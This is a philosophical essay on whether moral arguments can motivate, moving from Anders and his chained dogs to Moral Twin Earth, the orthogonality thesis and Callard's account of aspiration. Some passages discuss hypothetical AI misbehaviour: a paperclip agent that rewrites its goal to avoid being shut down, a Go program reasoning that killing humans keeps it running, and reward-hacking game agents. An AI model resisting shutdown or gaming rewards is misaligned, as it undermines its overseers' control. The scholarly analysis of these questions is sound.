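The desire to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrong turns out to include, is also useful when people are morally uncertain. Suppose Anders's neighbour keeps lambs and minds causing them pain, but isn't troubled by killing them painlessly. Then a friend's argument leaves him thinking there is a one in five chance that even a painless killing seriously wrongs the lamb. His concern about pain gives him no reason to hesitate, so if he does, it is because he doesn't want to do wrong. He is then reasoning like the agent that was unsure whether only paperclips were good, and he seems conscientious, not fetishistic. Lillehammer similarly argues that while people's values are changing fundamentally, caring about what is right may be all that keeps them acting morally.

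James Dreier tried to describe an externalist psychology without the fetish. He first considered a person who acquires a new, direct desire whenever she comes to believe something is right. According to Bosco, this model fails in cases of moral uncertainty. The neighbour, for example, doesn't believe that painless killing is wrong, so he would acquire no new desire. Dreier preferred to suppose that good people have a second-order desire to desire what is right, which causes them to want particular right things for their own sake. Smith would call this just as self-absorbed, but Dreier doesn't think anyone could reasonably object to wanting to be moved by what makes acts right.

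*Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* points out that "she wants to do what's right" has a third, "non-specific" reading, which the linguist Janet Fodor first identified. For example, Lena might want to help somebody in trouble, which is in fact right, without having a particular person in mind or thinking of helping as right. That would be less precious than the de dicto desire. But it leaves open whom to help, not what is good, so it wouldn't make her responsive to an argument that something other than helping matters.

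Smith may be right that the best people seldom rely on a de dicto desire to do whatever is right. The neighbour could still appeal to one, since someone who makes a fetish of doing right is much easier to argue with than an amoralist. But if that desire were Anders's only motive for unchaining the dogs, he would be helping them for the sake of doing right, just as he once built a fence for the sake of the vets' bills. Their welfare would have final value for him only if something further happened, such as the change that Dreier describes.

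### When two people fill the word differently

Suppose Anders says he does want to do what is good. The neighbour tells him that unchaining the dogs would be good, and expects him to do it. But by "good" Anders may have meant whatever keeps the farm in the family. Then the neighbour's argument equivocates, as if he had told someone who wanted to sit on a river bank that there was a bank on the high street. Or the two men may mean the same thing by "good" and disagree about what is good. It isn't obvious how to tell which is happening.

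Philosophers have approached this question by comparing "good" with "water". Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid that people drink and call "water" is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains, most people think the word refers to different things on the two planets. This makes sense if "water" refers to whatever substance regulates how a community uses the word. Then a chemist from Earth who says water is H₂O and a chemist from Twin Earth who says it isn't can both be correct.

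Richard Boyd and David Brink hoped to explain moral words in a similar way. "Good" would refer to some natural property that regulates how people use the word, even if nobody could define "good" in natural terms. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue that this ends in relativism. They suppose that all humans, after ideal reflection, would accept a moral theory based on consequences, while all Martians would accept one based on duties. On Boyd and Brink's approach, human and Martian moral words would refer to different properties. A human who said that breaking a certain promise was right and a Martian who said that it was wrong could both be correct. But if humans and Martians met and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about who was right.

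The better-known version of the example, called Moral Twin Earth, stipulates that two different properties regulate how people on the two planets use their moral words. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) contrasts this with Putnam's case. The two communities in Putnam's case do not seem to disagree about water, but the two in Moral Twin Earth do seem to disagree about what is right.

Horgan and Timmons find a similar pattern in a disagreement between two real people. Putnam described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought all government welfare spending was impermissible, including spending on public schools. If poor children grew up illiterate as a result, the colleague thought, private charity would have to address it. Putnam thought this view rested on an implausible belief in absolute property rights. Both men had thought hard about the question, and they seem unlikely to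 have agreed even if either man's views had been made more coherent. If each man's moral words took their meaning from his own standards, they weren't disagreeing at all, which is hard to believe.

These intuitions could be misleading, and Horgan and Timmons treat them as strong evidence, not proof. Some realists reply that two people's moral words could refer to different properties and still share enough meaning for a real disagreement. But if people with such different standards can mean the same thing by "good", the shared meaning must be quite thin. Horgan and Timmons consider letting the meaning of moral words depend only on platitudes that everybody accepts, such as that one ought not to do what is wrong. They think there are too few of these to determine what the words refer to. If "good" has a thin meaning, the neighbour and Anders can disagree about the same question, but the word's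 meaning gives the neighbour no premise about animals that Anders has to accept. A richer meaning that includes sparing animals pain would give him that premise, but Anders may not be using the word in that sense.

Yudkowsky gives moral words a rich meaning. In *The Meaning of Right* he compares "right" with "sexy". We usually think that whether something is sexy depends on who is looking, but we could fix one person's tastes and use "sexy" to mean whatever suits them, no matter who is looking. Yudkowsky thinks "right" works in this second way. He uses it to name one enormous standard that includes whether anybody died, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and whether justice has been done. The standard also includes the arguments that would change his mind. If somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right, even though he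 would want to do it.

Nobody can write this standard out in full, so people can be unsure or mistaken about what it implies. Arbital compares this with counting apples on a table. People can miscount, and a pill that made them miscount wouldn't change the number of apples. "Right" would then be a placeholder in roughly the way "the billionth digit of pi" is for someone who hasn't looked it up. Its content is already fixed, and argument helps people discover it.

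Yudkowsky (2008), in *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, adds that nobody can detach the word "good" from things like happiness and truth and apply it to something else. He asks how anyone could tell a "good" with no content from a "bad" with no content. In the comments, a reader, Richard, raised much the same objection that Horgan and Timmons made to Boyd and Brink. He argued that Bob and Sally are disagreeing when Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, but that if each is talking about their own standard, both could be correct.

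Yudkowsky would reply that human beings are probably similar enough for most moral disputes to be real. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says that two people arguing about what is right are arguing about what they would come to believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He has good reason to expect a lot of overlap, since people share most of their psychology. But he admits that if two people want equal shares of a pie and a psychopath insists on having all of it, there may be nothing left to do except tell him that fairness means a third each. Anders might be another exception. Yudkowsky would also have to say that the Martians are talking about something else, however long they argued with us.

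So his claim that the paperclip agent doesn't disagree with us rests partly on a theory of what moral words mean. If "good" names a fixed human standard, an agent that pursues paperclips makes no claim about that standard. But if speakers share only the practice of using "good" to settle what to do, then an agent that said plan F was the thing to do would disagree with us about what to do, even if it agreed with us about every fact.

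The neighbour can at least find out whether he and Anders share more than the word "good" by following Yudkowsky's recommendation to replace a word like "right" with what it stands for. If Anders will say that he wants to do what is good, but not that he wants to spare animals pain, the neighbour still has to persuade him that sparing animals pain is part of what is good.

### What people value and what others tell them to value

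The phrase "human values" can cause a similar confusion. Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, takes people's values to be roughly the things they yearn for when they imagine them, a feeling he calls "yumminess". He uses "goodness" to mean whatever messages people spread about what others should value. Parents and teachers tell children that it is good to share, to follow rules and not to pick their noses, and he suspects that some of these messages persist because they make children easier to manage. These messages often don't change what people want. A gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality usually remains attracted to men, and may also feel ashamed.

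If the neighbour tells Anders, "You value kindness, as everybody does", he may be making this mistake. Anders has probably heard since childhood that he should be kind, and could repeat that without feeling any pull towards kindness. Similarly, someone might say that AI systems should serve human values and then list the things people call good, without checking how much people actually want them. Wentworth doesn't conclude that people should ignore what others call good. Someone who followed only the feelings of the moment could easily end up broke, in prison or without friends.

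Readers raised several objections. One described a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of clothing she picked up from older teenagers and celebrities, so that a social message has become something she really wants. Wentworth agreed that it is then one of her values, wherever it came from. Another reader counted helping sick friends among his values, although the thought of delivering their groceries just felt annoying. A third pointed out that a heroin addict feels a strong pull towards something society condemns, so on Wentworth's account he is in the same position as the gay man. The reader thought the two men differed in what they want to want. The addict may be right that he wants to be free of his craving, while a man who has learned to hate his own sexuality may be wrong to think he wants to be free of it. We can't detect this difference from how strongly either man feels.

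Wentworth's definition of goodness as only what people tell each other to value has a further problem. Suppose that Anders, in the valley where everyone chains their dogs, works out for himself that this is wrong. By Wentworth's definition, he would be mistaken until his opinion caught on. Wentworth is right to separate what people want from what others tell them to want, but a reformer who calls something good may not mean either.

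One of Wentworth's critics thinks his feelings and society's messages could both be sources of what he calls his "real values". He expects to learn what these are only after much more philosophy, and in the meantime he tries to avoid doing anything that might be very bad by their standard. A moral argument could change what he does even if it appealed to nothing he now enjoys, because he already wants to act on his real values, whatever they turn out to be.

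## Is there an argument that every sufficiently intelligent mind would accept?

An appeal to someone's wish to do what is good works only on people who have that wish. The neighbour may hope for an argument that would move anyone clever enough to follow it, whatever they cared about beforehand. If universalist moral internalism is true, such an argument should exist, and Anders either hasn't heard it or hasn't understood it.

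### The little grey man

Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, that no argument could persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, so accepting an argument is a physical event. Suppose that when a machine accepts the argument, one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. Someone could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under that transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out just then and sets the output to −3 volts. The second machine then doesn't accept the argument. For the argument to persuade it too, something not built into the machine would have to appear and stop the little man. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

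He also points out that a trillion bits could describe an enormous number of different minds, so any claim about all of them has an enormous number of chances to be false. This adds little, because some claims are true of every mind by definition. A universalist would say that being moved by what is right is part of understanding it. The example of the grey man is more convincing because it shows how to build an exception. But it shows only that a machine could fail to accept the argument, not that the machine would have understood it. A calculator with a little man inside could deny that 7 + 5 = 12 without understanding arithmetic.

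Yudkowsky's argument applies to mathematics and science as well as to morality. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next ball is red is 5/7. A mind that started with different assumptions about the barrel could follow the laws of probability just as carefully and arrive at 2/7. Another might start certain that a machine had filled the barrel by choosing each ball independently, with a 1/4 chance of red. It would answer 1/4 however many red balls came out.

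Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) raises a similar difficulty about logic. The Tortoise considers a short argument from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still doesn't accept Z, because it hasn't yet granted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, but then needs E for the same reason. When the narrator comes back some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps.

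Achilles wrongly treats the step from the premises to the conclusion as another premise. However many premises a mind accepts, it still has to draw the conclusion. The neighbour gets no further than Achilles if he adds, "And if the chain causes pain, you should take it off," because Anders can agree to that too and stay by the stove.

But the Tortoise is being unreasonable. Z does follow, whether or not the Tortoise accepts it, and someone who never drew a conclusion from an "if" sentence wouldn't seem to know what "if" means. A universalist can say something similar about Anders and the word "wrong". So the lack of an argument that would convince every possible mind is no evidence against moral truth. There may be people who wouldn't be persuaded by any evidence that the Earth is billions of years old, but that gives nobody else a reason to doubt its age.

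### Every mind, or every rational mind?

People who hope for a universal argument usually want one that would convince every sane and intelligent mind, even if it wouldn't convince the Tortoise. The best arguments in mathematics and physics do seem universal in that sense. Whether any moral argument is depends on what "sane and intelligent" means. If it just means being convinced by the arguments we think are good, then any moral argument we think is good is universal by definition, and so is an argument that Bach is better than Handel, if we think that one is good.

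A more independent test is whether rejecting an argument makes an agent worse at getting what it wants. If a creature wants to live and knows that a drink is poisonous, but concludes that it should drink it, it will soon die. A creature that can't add will build bad bridges. Moral arguments do much worse on this test, because the agent that values only paperclips seems to lose nothing by ignoring suffering, at least while nobody can punish it.

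A moral realist can fairly object that the test detects only mistakes that harm something the agent already cares about. But a realist who relies on this objection gives up the claim that an agent must be moral to be effective. People who worry about powerful machines mostly want to know whether that claim is true.

### The orthogonality thesis

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" in this practical sense, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He says "more or less" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple agent couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent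 for long.

The thesis fits well with the Humean theory of motivation, but Bostrom points out that it could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. A very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or its mind might contain nothing much like beliefs and desires. Or it might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation the beliefs produced. This last possibility is compatible with much of what the universalist claims. Every intelligent mind that understood the dogs' suffering might come to care about it a little. Argument could then give any such mind a new final value, though some would still turn the dogs into paperclips because they wanted paperclips more.

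Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they wouldn't forget to grow food in the meantime. According to the weak form, some possible agent could do the same thinking just because it wanted paperclips. According to the strong form, this agent needn't be any more complicated, inefficient or deluded than people who did it for the money. The strong form would be false if, for example, the agent could keep its goal only through a blind spot about how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it less intelligent.

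Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a version of the orthogonality thesis by setting out what its opponents have to believe. He excludes goals that are too complex to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An opponent must then believe that there is some other goal that no efficient system could pursue. The opponent must also believe that a human society would fail to design such a system even if it badly wanted to and had a million years and huge resources, and that a society that tried to pursue the goal itself would fail too.

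Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what would happen. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips. That system would ask the oracle which of its options led to the most paperclips and choose that one. Together they would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why its answers would be useless to a system with the wrong goal.

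This is a strong argument that great skill can serve a bad goal. It is a weaker argument about understanding, because the combined system might grasp morality no better than a firm with an excellent forecasting department. A universalist can therefore insist that no such system truly understands what is right, but the system would be no less dangerous to anyone in its way. As Yudkowsky says about definitions of intelligence that exclude paperclip agents, a choice of words doesn't change what such an agent does or how powerful it is.

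### Could a machine think about everything except its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who warn about superintelligent machines rely on two different ideas of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, and Müller and Cannon accept that it could go with any goal. But the warnings also depend on the machine escaping human control, which they think would require general intelligence of the kind people have, including the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that winning isn't the point, while an ordinary chess program only works out moves, however well it plays.

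A game-playing program would have to consider things outside the game to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, that works out that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a machine that could think of these things couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They suspect that the line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

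Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require a line between intelligence and moral reasoning, because it only separates intelligence from goals. A superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than anyone and still have no wish to act on its conclusions.

The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a more detailed reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but an intelligent person is less likely to conclude that it is. The Go machine can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the answer is no, because the number of wins is one of the things being held equal. If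 it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the answer may be yes, but obeying them is not one of the machine's goals.

So the line isn't arbitrary, since the thoughts that influence the machine are the ones that bear on winning. But a moral realist will say that Häggström has left out a meaning of "bad". Killing everyone might simply be bad, whatever the machine wants and whichever code of rules we consult. Häggström recognises this and treats moral realism as a separate challenge.

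Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That seems hasty, because people often come to care about a religion or a political cause for its own sake. He also suggests, more plausibly, that humans and AI systems are very different, so reflection might change people's final goals without changing a machine's.

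### Gandhi's pill

Even a machine that could revise its goal might have a good reason not to. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to be killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. The agent that values only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so the change would be bad for his present goal.

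The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that the agent would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. If it did switch, its goal must have been something else all along, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He admits this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what Lindenfors was questioning.

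The comparison with Gandhi is also weak because he gets to decide whether to take the pill, while people don't usually decide whether to let something persuade them. Roberta, the student who saw the film about textile workers, didn't first ask whether caring about them would serve her existing aims. The Gandhi example shows that an intelligent agent wouldn't normally choose to change its final goal, but it leaves open whether thinking about something could change that goal without the agent choosing it. An agent that foresaw this might avoid moral philosophy, as some people avoid documentaries about slaughterhouses.

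Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they are. An agent unsure of its own values would have more reason to listen to a moral argument than one with a single goal that it fully understood.

### When changing a goal serves it

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might want others to trust it, or it might want to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are. It might already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its goal might take up more memory than it was worth.

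Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip agent of roughly human intelligence that realises its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, and later makes its code easier to read so that they can check.

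Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of surviving if it keeps its old goal, and would make 1,000 paperclips if it survived. With the new goal, it is sure to survive and will make 500. It can expect 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 paperclips if it keeps its old goal and 500 if it adopts the new one, so it adopts the new one.

Reasoning has given the agent a new final value: it cares about the programmers, and will still care when it has nothing left to fear from them. Humeans can accept this, because the reasoning started from a desire for paperclips. But the agent changed because of what it stood to save, much as Anders did when he built the fence, and not because anything about the programmers' lives struck it as worth caring about.

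Häggström gives a starker example, in which a more powerful AI orders the paperclip agent to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the agent refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the agent obeys, there will be 10¹⁷ paperclips. The agent works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

How often this would happen depends on the agent's surroundings. Miller and colleagues think that an agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no need to change its goal. An agent with a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes, provided the rivals could at least partly observe its goal. If thousands of equally powerful agents were struggling to survive, they might end up with nearly the same goal even if they had started with very different ones.

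Miller and colleagues therefore reject the claim that intelligence and goals can combine freely in every environment, which they call the strong orthogonality thesis. They accept a weak thesis, that more or less any combination is possible in some environment or other. Yudkowsky uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction, so someone can accept his strong form while rejecting theirs. The shared goal they predict would help agents to bargain and survive, and would include kindness to dogs only if that kindness also helped.

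### If morality is real, knowable and motivating

Häggström had already examined moral realism as a possible weakness in this account of AI goals in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). In the later paper he sets out what would have to be true for intelligence to make a machine moral:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
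3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip agent will discover what is right and give up paperclips, unless making them is right. Häggström doubts that it holds but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He also points out that it might not protect humanity even if it does hold. If the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximised, a moral superintelligence might replace people with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

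The premises have some support among metaethicists. Dung reports that 65 per cent of the metaethicists in the 2020 survey favoured moral realism and 41 per cent favoured internalism. If their opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the figure lower.

But the internalism in the survey is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and Dung argues that it doesn't imply that a superintelligent machine would behave morally. He imagines a machine that condemns killing and then kills everyone. A strict internalist can deny that the machine made a genuine moral judgement. An internalist who limits the claim to psychologically normal or practically rational agents can say that the machine isn't such an agent.

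Häggström can reply that he needs a stronger kind of internalism, and Dung hasn't shown that the stronger kind is false. But then Häggström can't count the internalists in the survey as supporters. Ordinary internalism also makes it harder to defend the premise that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn moral truths. On that view, a very intelligent machine that nothing could motivate to be moral couldn't make moral judgements, and so couldn't know what is right.

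Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström supposes that an agent's goal may change as the agent reflects, and asks which goals it could settle on. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is true, only on morality. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of stable goals, with each agent's starting point determining which one it reached. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals would be stable in powerful AI systems, and that kindness to humans might not be among them.

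### Would most intelligent minds see what matters?

Someone could accept that an intelligent mind might have any goal and still expect most intelligent minds to be moral. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to morally relevant features of the world and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a machine with high general intelligence would probably have learned both, and removing its moral sensitivity would damage its other abilities. His evidence included cognitive deficits in psychopaths.

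Dung gives Railton the same answer he gave Müller and Cannon, that moral ability isn't moral motivation. This answer works if responding to suffering just means detecting it. But Railton wrote of being "appropriately responsive", and someone who detects suffering and doesn't mind it may not be responding appropriately. If Railton meant that learning to think well and learning to care are connected, Dung's distinction doesn't refute him, though his suggestion still needs evidence.

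The evidence from psychopathic offenders is too mixed to answer this question. Armstrong lists brilliant scientists and mathematicians with very different characters. He counts Darwin as very humanitarian, and Oswald Teichmüller and Shirō Ishii among those who did evil. The list shows that scientific brilliance doesn't guarantee decency, but brilliant people could still tend to be more decent, and the list includes only human beings.

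Some moral realists reason that a superintelligent machine would discover mathematical and logical truths that nobody had taught it, so it should discover moral truths too. It would see that pain on a Tuesday is as bad as pain on any other day, and that paperclips aren't worth making. They also find it strange that a machine would master moral philosophy, if only to manipulate people, but never use it to question its own goal.

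Other realists doubt that intelligence is enough. A false belief in mathematics may lead to a contradiction that a clever agent can notice, but a false moral outlook can be perfectly coherent, like that of Gibbard's Caligula. If reasoning mainly makes an outlook more coherent, it will move a mind towards a coherent outlook close to the one it started with, and nothing may distinguish the true outlook from other coherent ones. On this view, people know that agony matters because their starting outlook was roughly right, and a machine that started out valuing paperclips might never learn it.

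### Minds trained on human writing

The starting points of real machines depend on how people make them. Bostrom's thesis is about what is logically possible, and he notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent any particular goal would be easy in practice. In 2012 he thought it would be easier to build an AI that wanted to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. That is less obvious now that developers train large language models to predict text that people wrote.

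In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models trained on human writing. Most writers approve of helping people and disapprove of murder, so a model that learns from their writing absorbs their values along with their knowledge. If a user asks for a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, the model won't propose using human flesh as a raw material, even if it knows a way to do it, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step.

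Heylighen also thinks that an agent that cared only about maximising one thing couldn't cope with the real world. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers of 500 words, and no computer could check how well each one served the agent's goal. People and language models manage because they consider only what seems relevant, and Heylighen believes that they need a wide range of values to judge what is relevant.

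Heylighen is probably right that a model trained on human writing starts much closer to human concerns than a mind picked at random from all possible minds. But people also write about fraud and torture, and a model that predicts their writing must be able to continue a blackmail letter. The argument about relevance is weaker. Any agent needs a sense of what bears on its goal, but a burglar and a locksmith can have the same sense of what matters about a lock even if their values differ. Chess programs ignore most possible sequences of moves, and they don't need human values to do it.

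Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns more reward. Dung takes this method as some evidence for the orthogonality thesis, because developers can use it to make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward they can specify. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to circle collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether every sort of reward could produce a system able to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If only some could, general intelligence would limit the goals of machines trained this way, though it might not limit those of all possible minds.

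The machine acquired these values through training, whether from text or from rewards, and no argument persuaded it to adopt them. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers whether more advanced systems might come to share human morality without anyone forcing them to. If there are objective moral truths, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and machines will agree about them, as they do about mathematical proofs. She doesn't think this is certain, partly because nobody knows exactly how to discover such truths. She also stresses that recognising an obligation doesn't compel anyone to meet it.

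Even without objective moral truths, machines might arrive at similar moral rules through convergent evolution, the process that gave sharks and dolphins their similar shapes. Groups whose members freely kill one another tend to die out, so creatures that need to cooperate may come to forbid killing within the group. But a machine that could rewrite itself might delete that rule once it no longer needed to cooperate.

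Sekatskaya compares this to taking a "Psychopathy Pill", which would stop a person caring about babies. She expects people with a moral sense to refuse it even for a reward, and thinks a machine that identified with its moral values would refuse too. She adds that people would have to grant the machine rights and stop threatening to modify it, since otherwise it would regard the values as imposed constraints. That condition is debatable, because children don't choose their upbringing, yet many come to identify with the values it gives them.

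Like Gandhi's pill, the Psychopathy Pill shows why an agent would protect its existing values, whatever they are. A machine that wants only paperclips has as much reason to keep its values as a machine that cares about people. Convergent evolution wouldn't protect everyone either. Creatures that adopt rules because they need one another have a reason to include those who can cooperate or retaliate, which gives them little reason to include a chained dog.

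## Can someone come to value something new for good reasons?

People sometimes try to acquire new goals, although an agent that knew exactly what it wanted would have reason to guard the ones it had. Suppose a student called Jane takes a course in classical music because she hopes to learn to love it. At first, symphonies bore her, and she promises herself a chocolate if she stays awake to the end. Two years later she listens for the sake of the music alone, so she has a new final value. She didn't get it from a drug or an electrode, or deduce it from anything she wanted before. If she acquired it for good reasons, perhaps Anders could come to care about his dogs in a similar way.

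### Learning to love music

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls what Jane is doing aspiration, the rational process by which people work to care about something new. In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) contrasts Jane with Brad, who takes the same course only for the grade. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music.

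It is hard to say what Jane's reason for listening is. If she said that music is worth hearing for its own sake, she would be claiming a love of it that she doesn't have yet. If she mentioned only the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) explains such cases by introducing a new kind of reason, a proleptic reason, which has two sides. One side, such as the grade, appeals to Jane as she is now. The other is the value of music, which only the person she is trying to become will fully understand. Jane knows that she grasps this value poorly, and she is trying to grasp it better.

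Callard thinks this offers a way out of a dilemma that she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018). If Jane's new value follows rationally from her old ones, she is only working out the implications of who she already was. If it doesn't follow, acquiring it is no more her own doing than inheriting money would be. Anders's neighbour seems to face the same choice between reasoning from what Anders already cares about and changing him by non-rational means.

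Callard answers that Jane looks up to the listener she hopes to become, and that this listener's standards, rather than Jane's old values, determine whether her efforts succeed. Jane's present desires and ideas can still cause everything she does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. Similarly, someone learning French may copy a vowel before she can hear how it differs from an English one. Whether she gets it right depends on a way of speaking she hasn't mastered yet.

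Aspiring to a value takes more than concluding that one should have it. Callard describes someone who realises that, given her feminism, she ought to value a kind of political activism that doesn't interest her. She still doesn't value it after reaching that conclusion. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, Callard says that to value something is to be disposed to believe it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to have feelings about it, such as a sense of loss when it is gone. Callard herself believes square dancing is valuable but has no interest in doing any. An argument might give someone the belief in an afternoon, but the desires and feelings usually take practice. Aspirants take classes, copy people they admire, repeat exercises, and pretend to enjoy things before they do.

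### Did she want it all along?

A Humean will say that Jane already wanted to become cultured, or to enjoy what other people enjoy. She took the course as a means to that, and hearing a lot of music gave her a new desire. The new desire started from an old one, as Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory requires.

In an interview with Marshall for 3:AM, Callard grants that an aspirant may want to seem sophisticated, but says that a true aspirant is embarrassed by this and is trying to become someone who isn't driven by such things. Callard describes this dissatisfaction as "an attempt to acquire a desire" rather than one more desire. She argues that a list of what the aspirant wants at each moment leaves out that she is changing, just as a list of the positions an arrow occupies in flight leaves out its motion, if motion is real. Callard concludes that proleptic reasons aren't internal reasons,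 because the aspirant can't reach them by reasoning from her current desires.

Callard is right that Jane wants more than to be cultured. She would refuse a pill that let her talk brilliantly about Mahler but left her bored by his music. But that shows only that the Humean picked the wrong desire. Jane wants to love music and is unhappy that she doesn't, and both are facts about her as she is now. A Humean can include her wish to change in a description of her present motives, just as a physicist can include an arrow's speed in a description of its state at a given moment. Williams could too, since he never limited the motivational set to desires.

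In Minds Almost Meeting's *Aspiration*, the economist Robin Hanson describes such cases differently. He prefers to think of people as having fixed basic values and learning facts about how to satisfy them. Someone who visits Paris and enjoys it has found out that he is the sort of person who likes Paris. A man who thinks he hates mushrooms may enjoy a lasagne and then a sauce before learning that both contained them. Callard answers that one could describe geometry in the same way. A pupil who works out how to draw a square with twice the area of another could be said to have discovered that he was always the sort of person who would reach that answer, but he still had to learn it. She accepts that anyone who comes to value something must have had the potential to, but considers this trivial.

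Hanson's description suits the mushrooms better than it suits Jane. One mouthful may be enough to reveal a taste, but Jane has to train her ear for two years, and a different teacher might have led her to love jazz and find symphonies dull. It would be odd to say that she secretly valued both all along. Callard's comparison also has a weakness. Pupils who understand the proof about the square will agree, whoever taught them, but Humeans dispute whether people who think carefully about music or dogs would agree in the same way.

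Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain how someone comes to value something new. He once detested running, although he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He tried to make himself enjoy running. It became easier, and he began to notice things he hadn't expected to like, such as his control over his tiredness. Eventually he loved running itself. He had enough reason to run at every stage, but the reasons changed and multiplied.

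He also denies that Jane's two motives have to form a special two-sided reason just because we can't simply add them together. A good athlete wants to win and wants opponents who might beat him, and there is nothing mysterious about these desires combining into a desire to beat strong opponents. It is also not unusual that Jane can't say exactly what she hopes to gain. People quarrelling with a friend seldom know all their own motives, but they still act intentionally. Jane can say that music seems to have something in it, and that people she respects can hear it.

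This explanation is simpler than Callard's and fits most of her examples. It also shows how someone can reach a new final value by reasonable steps, without having wanted that thing for its own sake at the start. But Katsafanas's reasons led him to keep running, and he came to love it through the running rather than as the conclusion of an argument.

### What the neighbour could build on

Callard tells Marshall that an aspirant must already have some desire that points at least roughly towards the new desire. Her model is Socrates talking to the young Alcibiades, who would rather die than rule only the Greeks. Without criticising this ambition, Socrates tries to show Alcibiades that his desire to rule the world is really a desire for wisdom and virtue.

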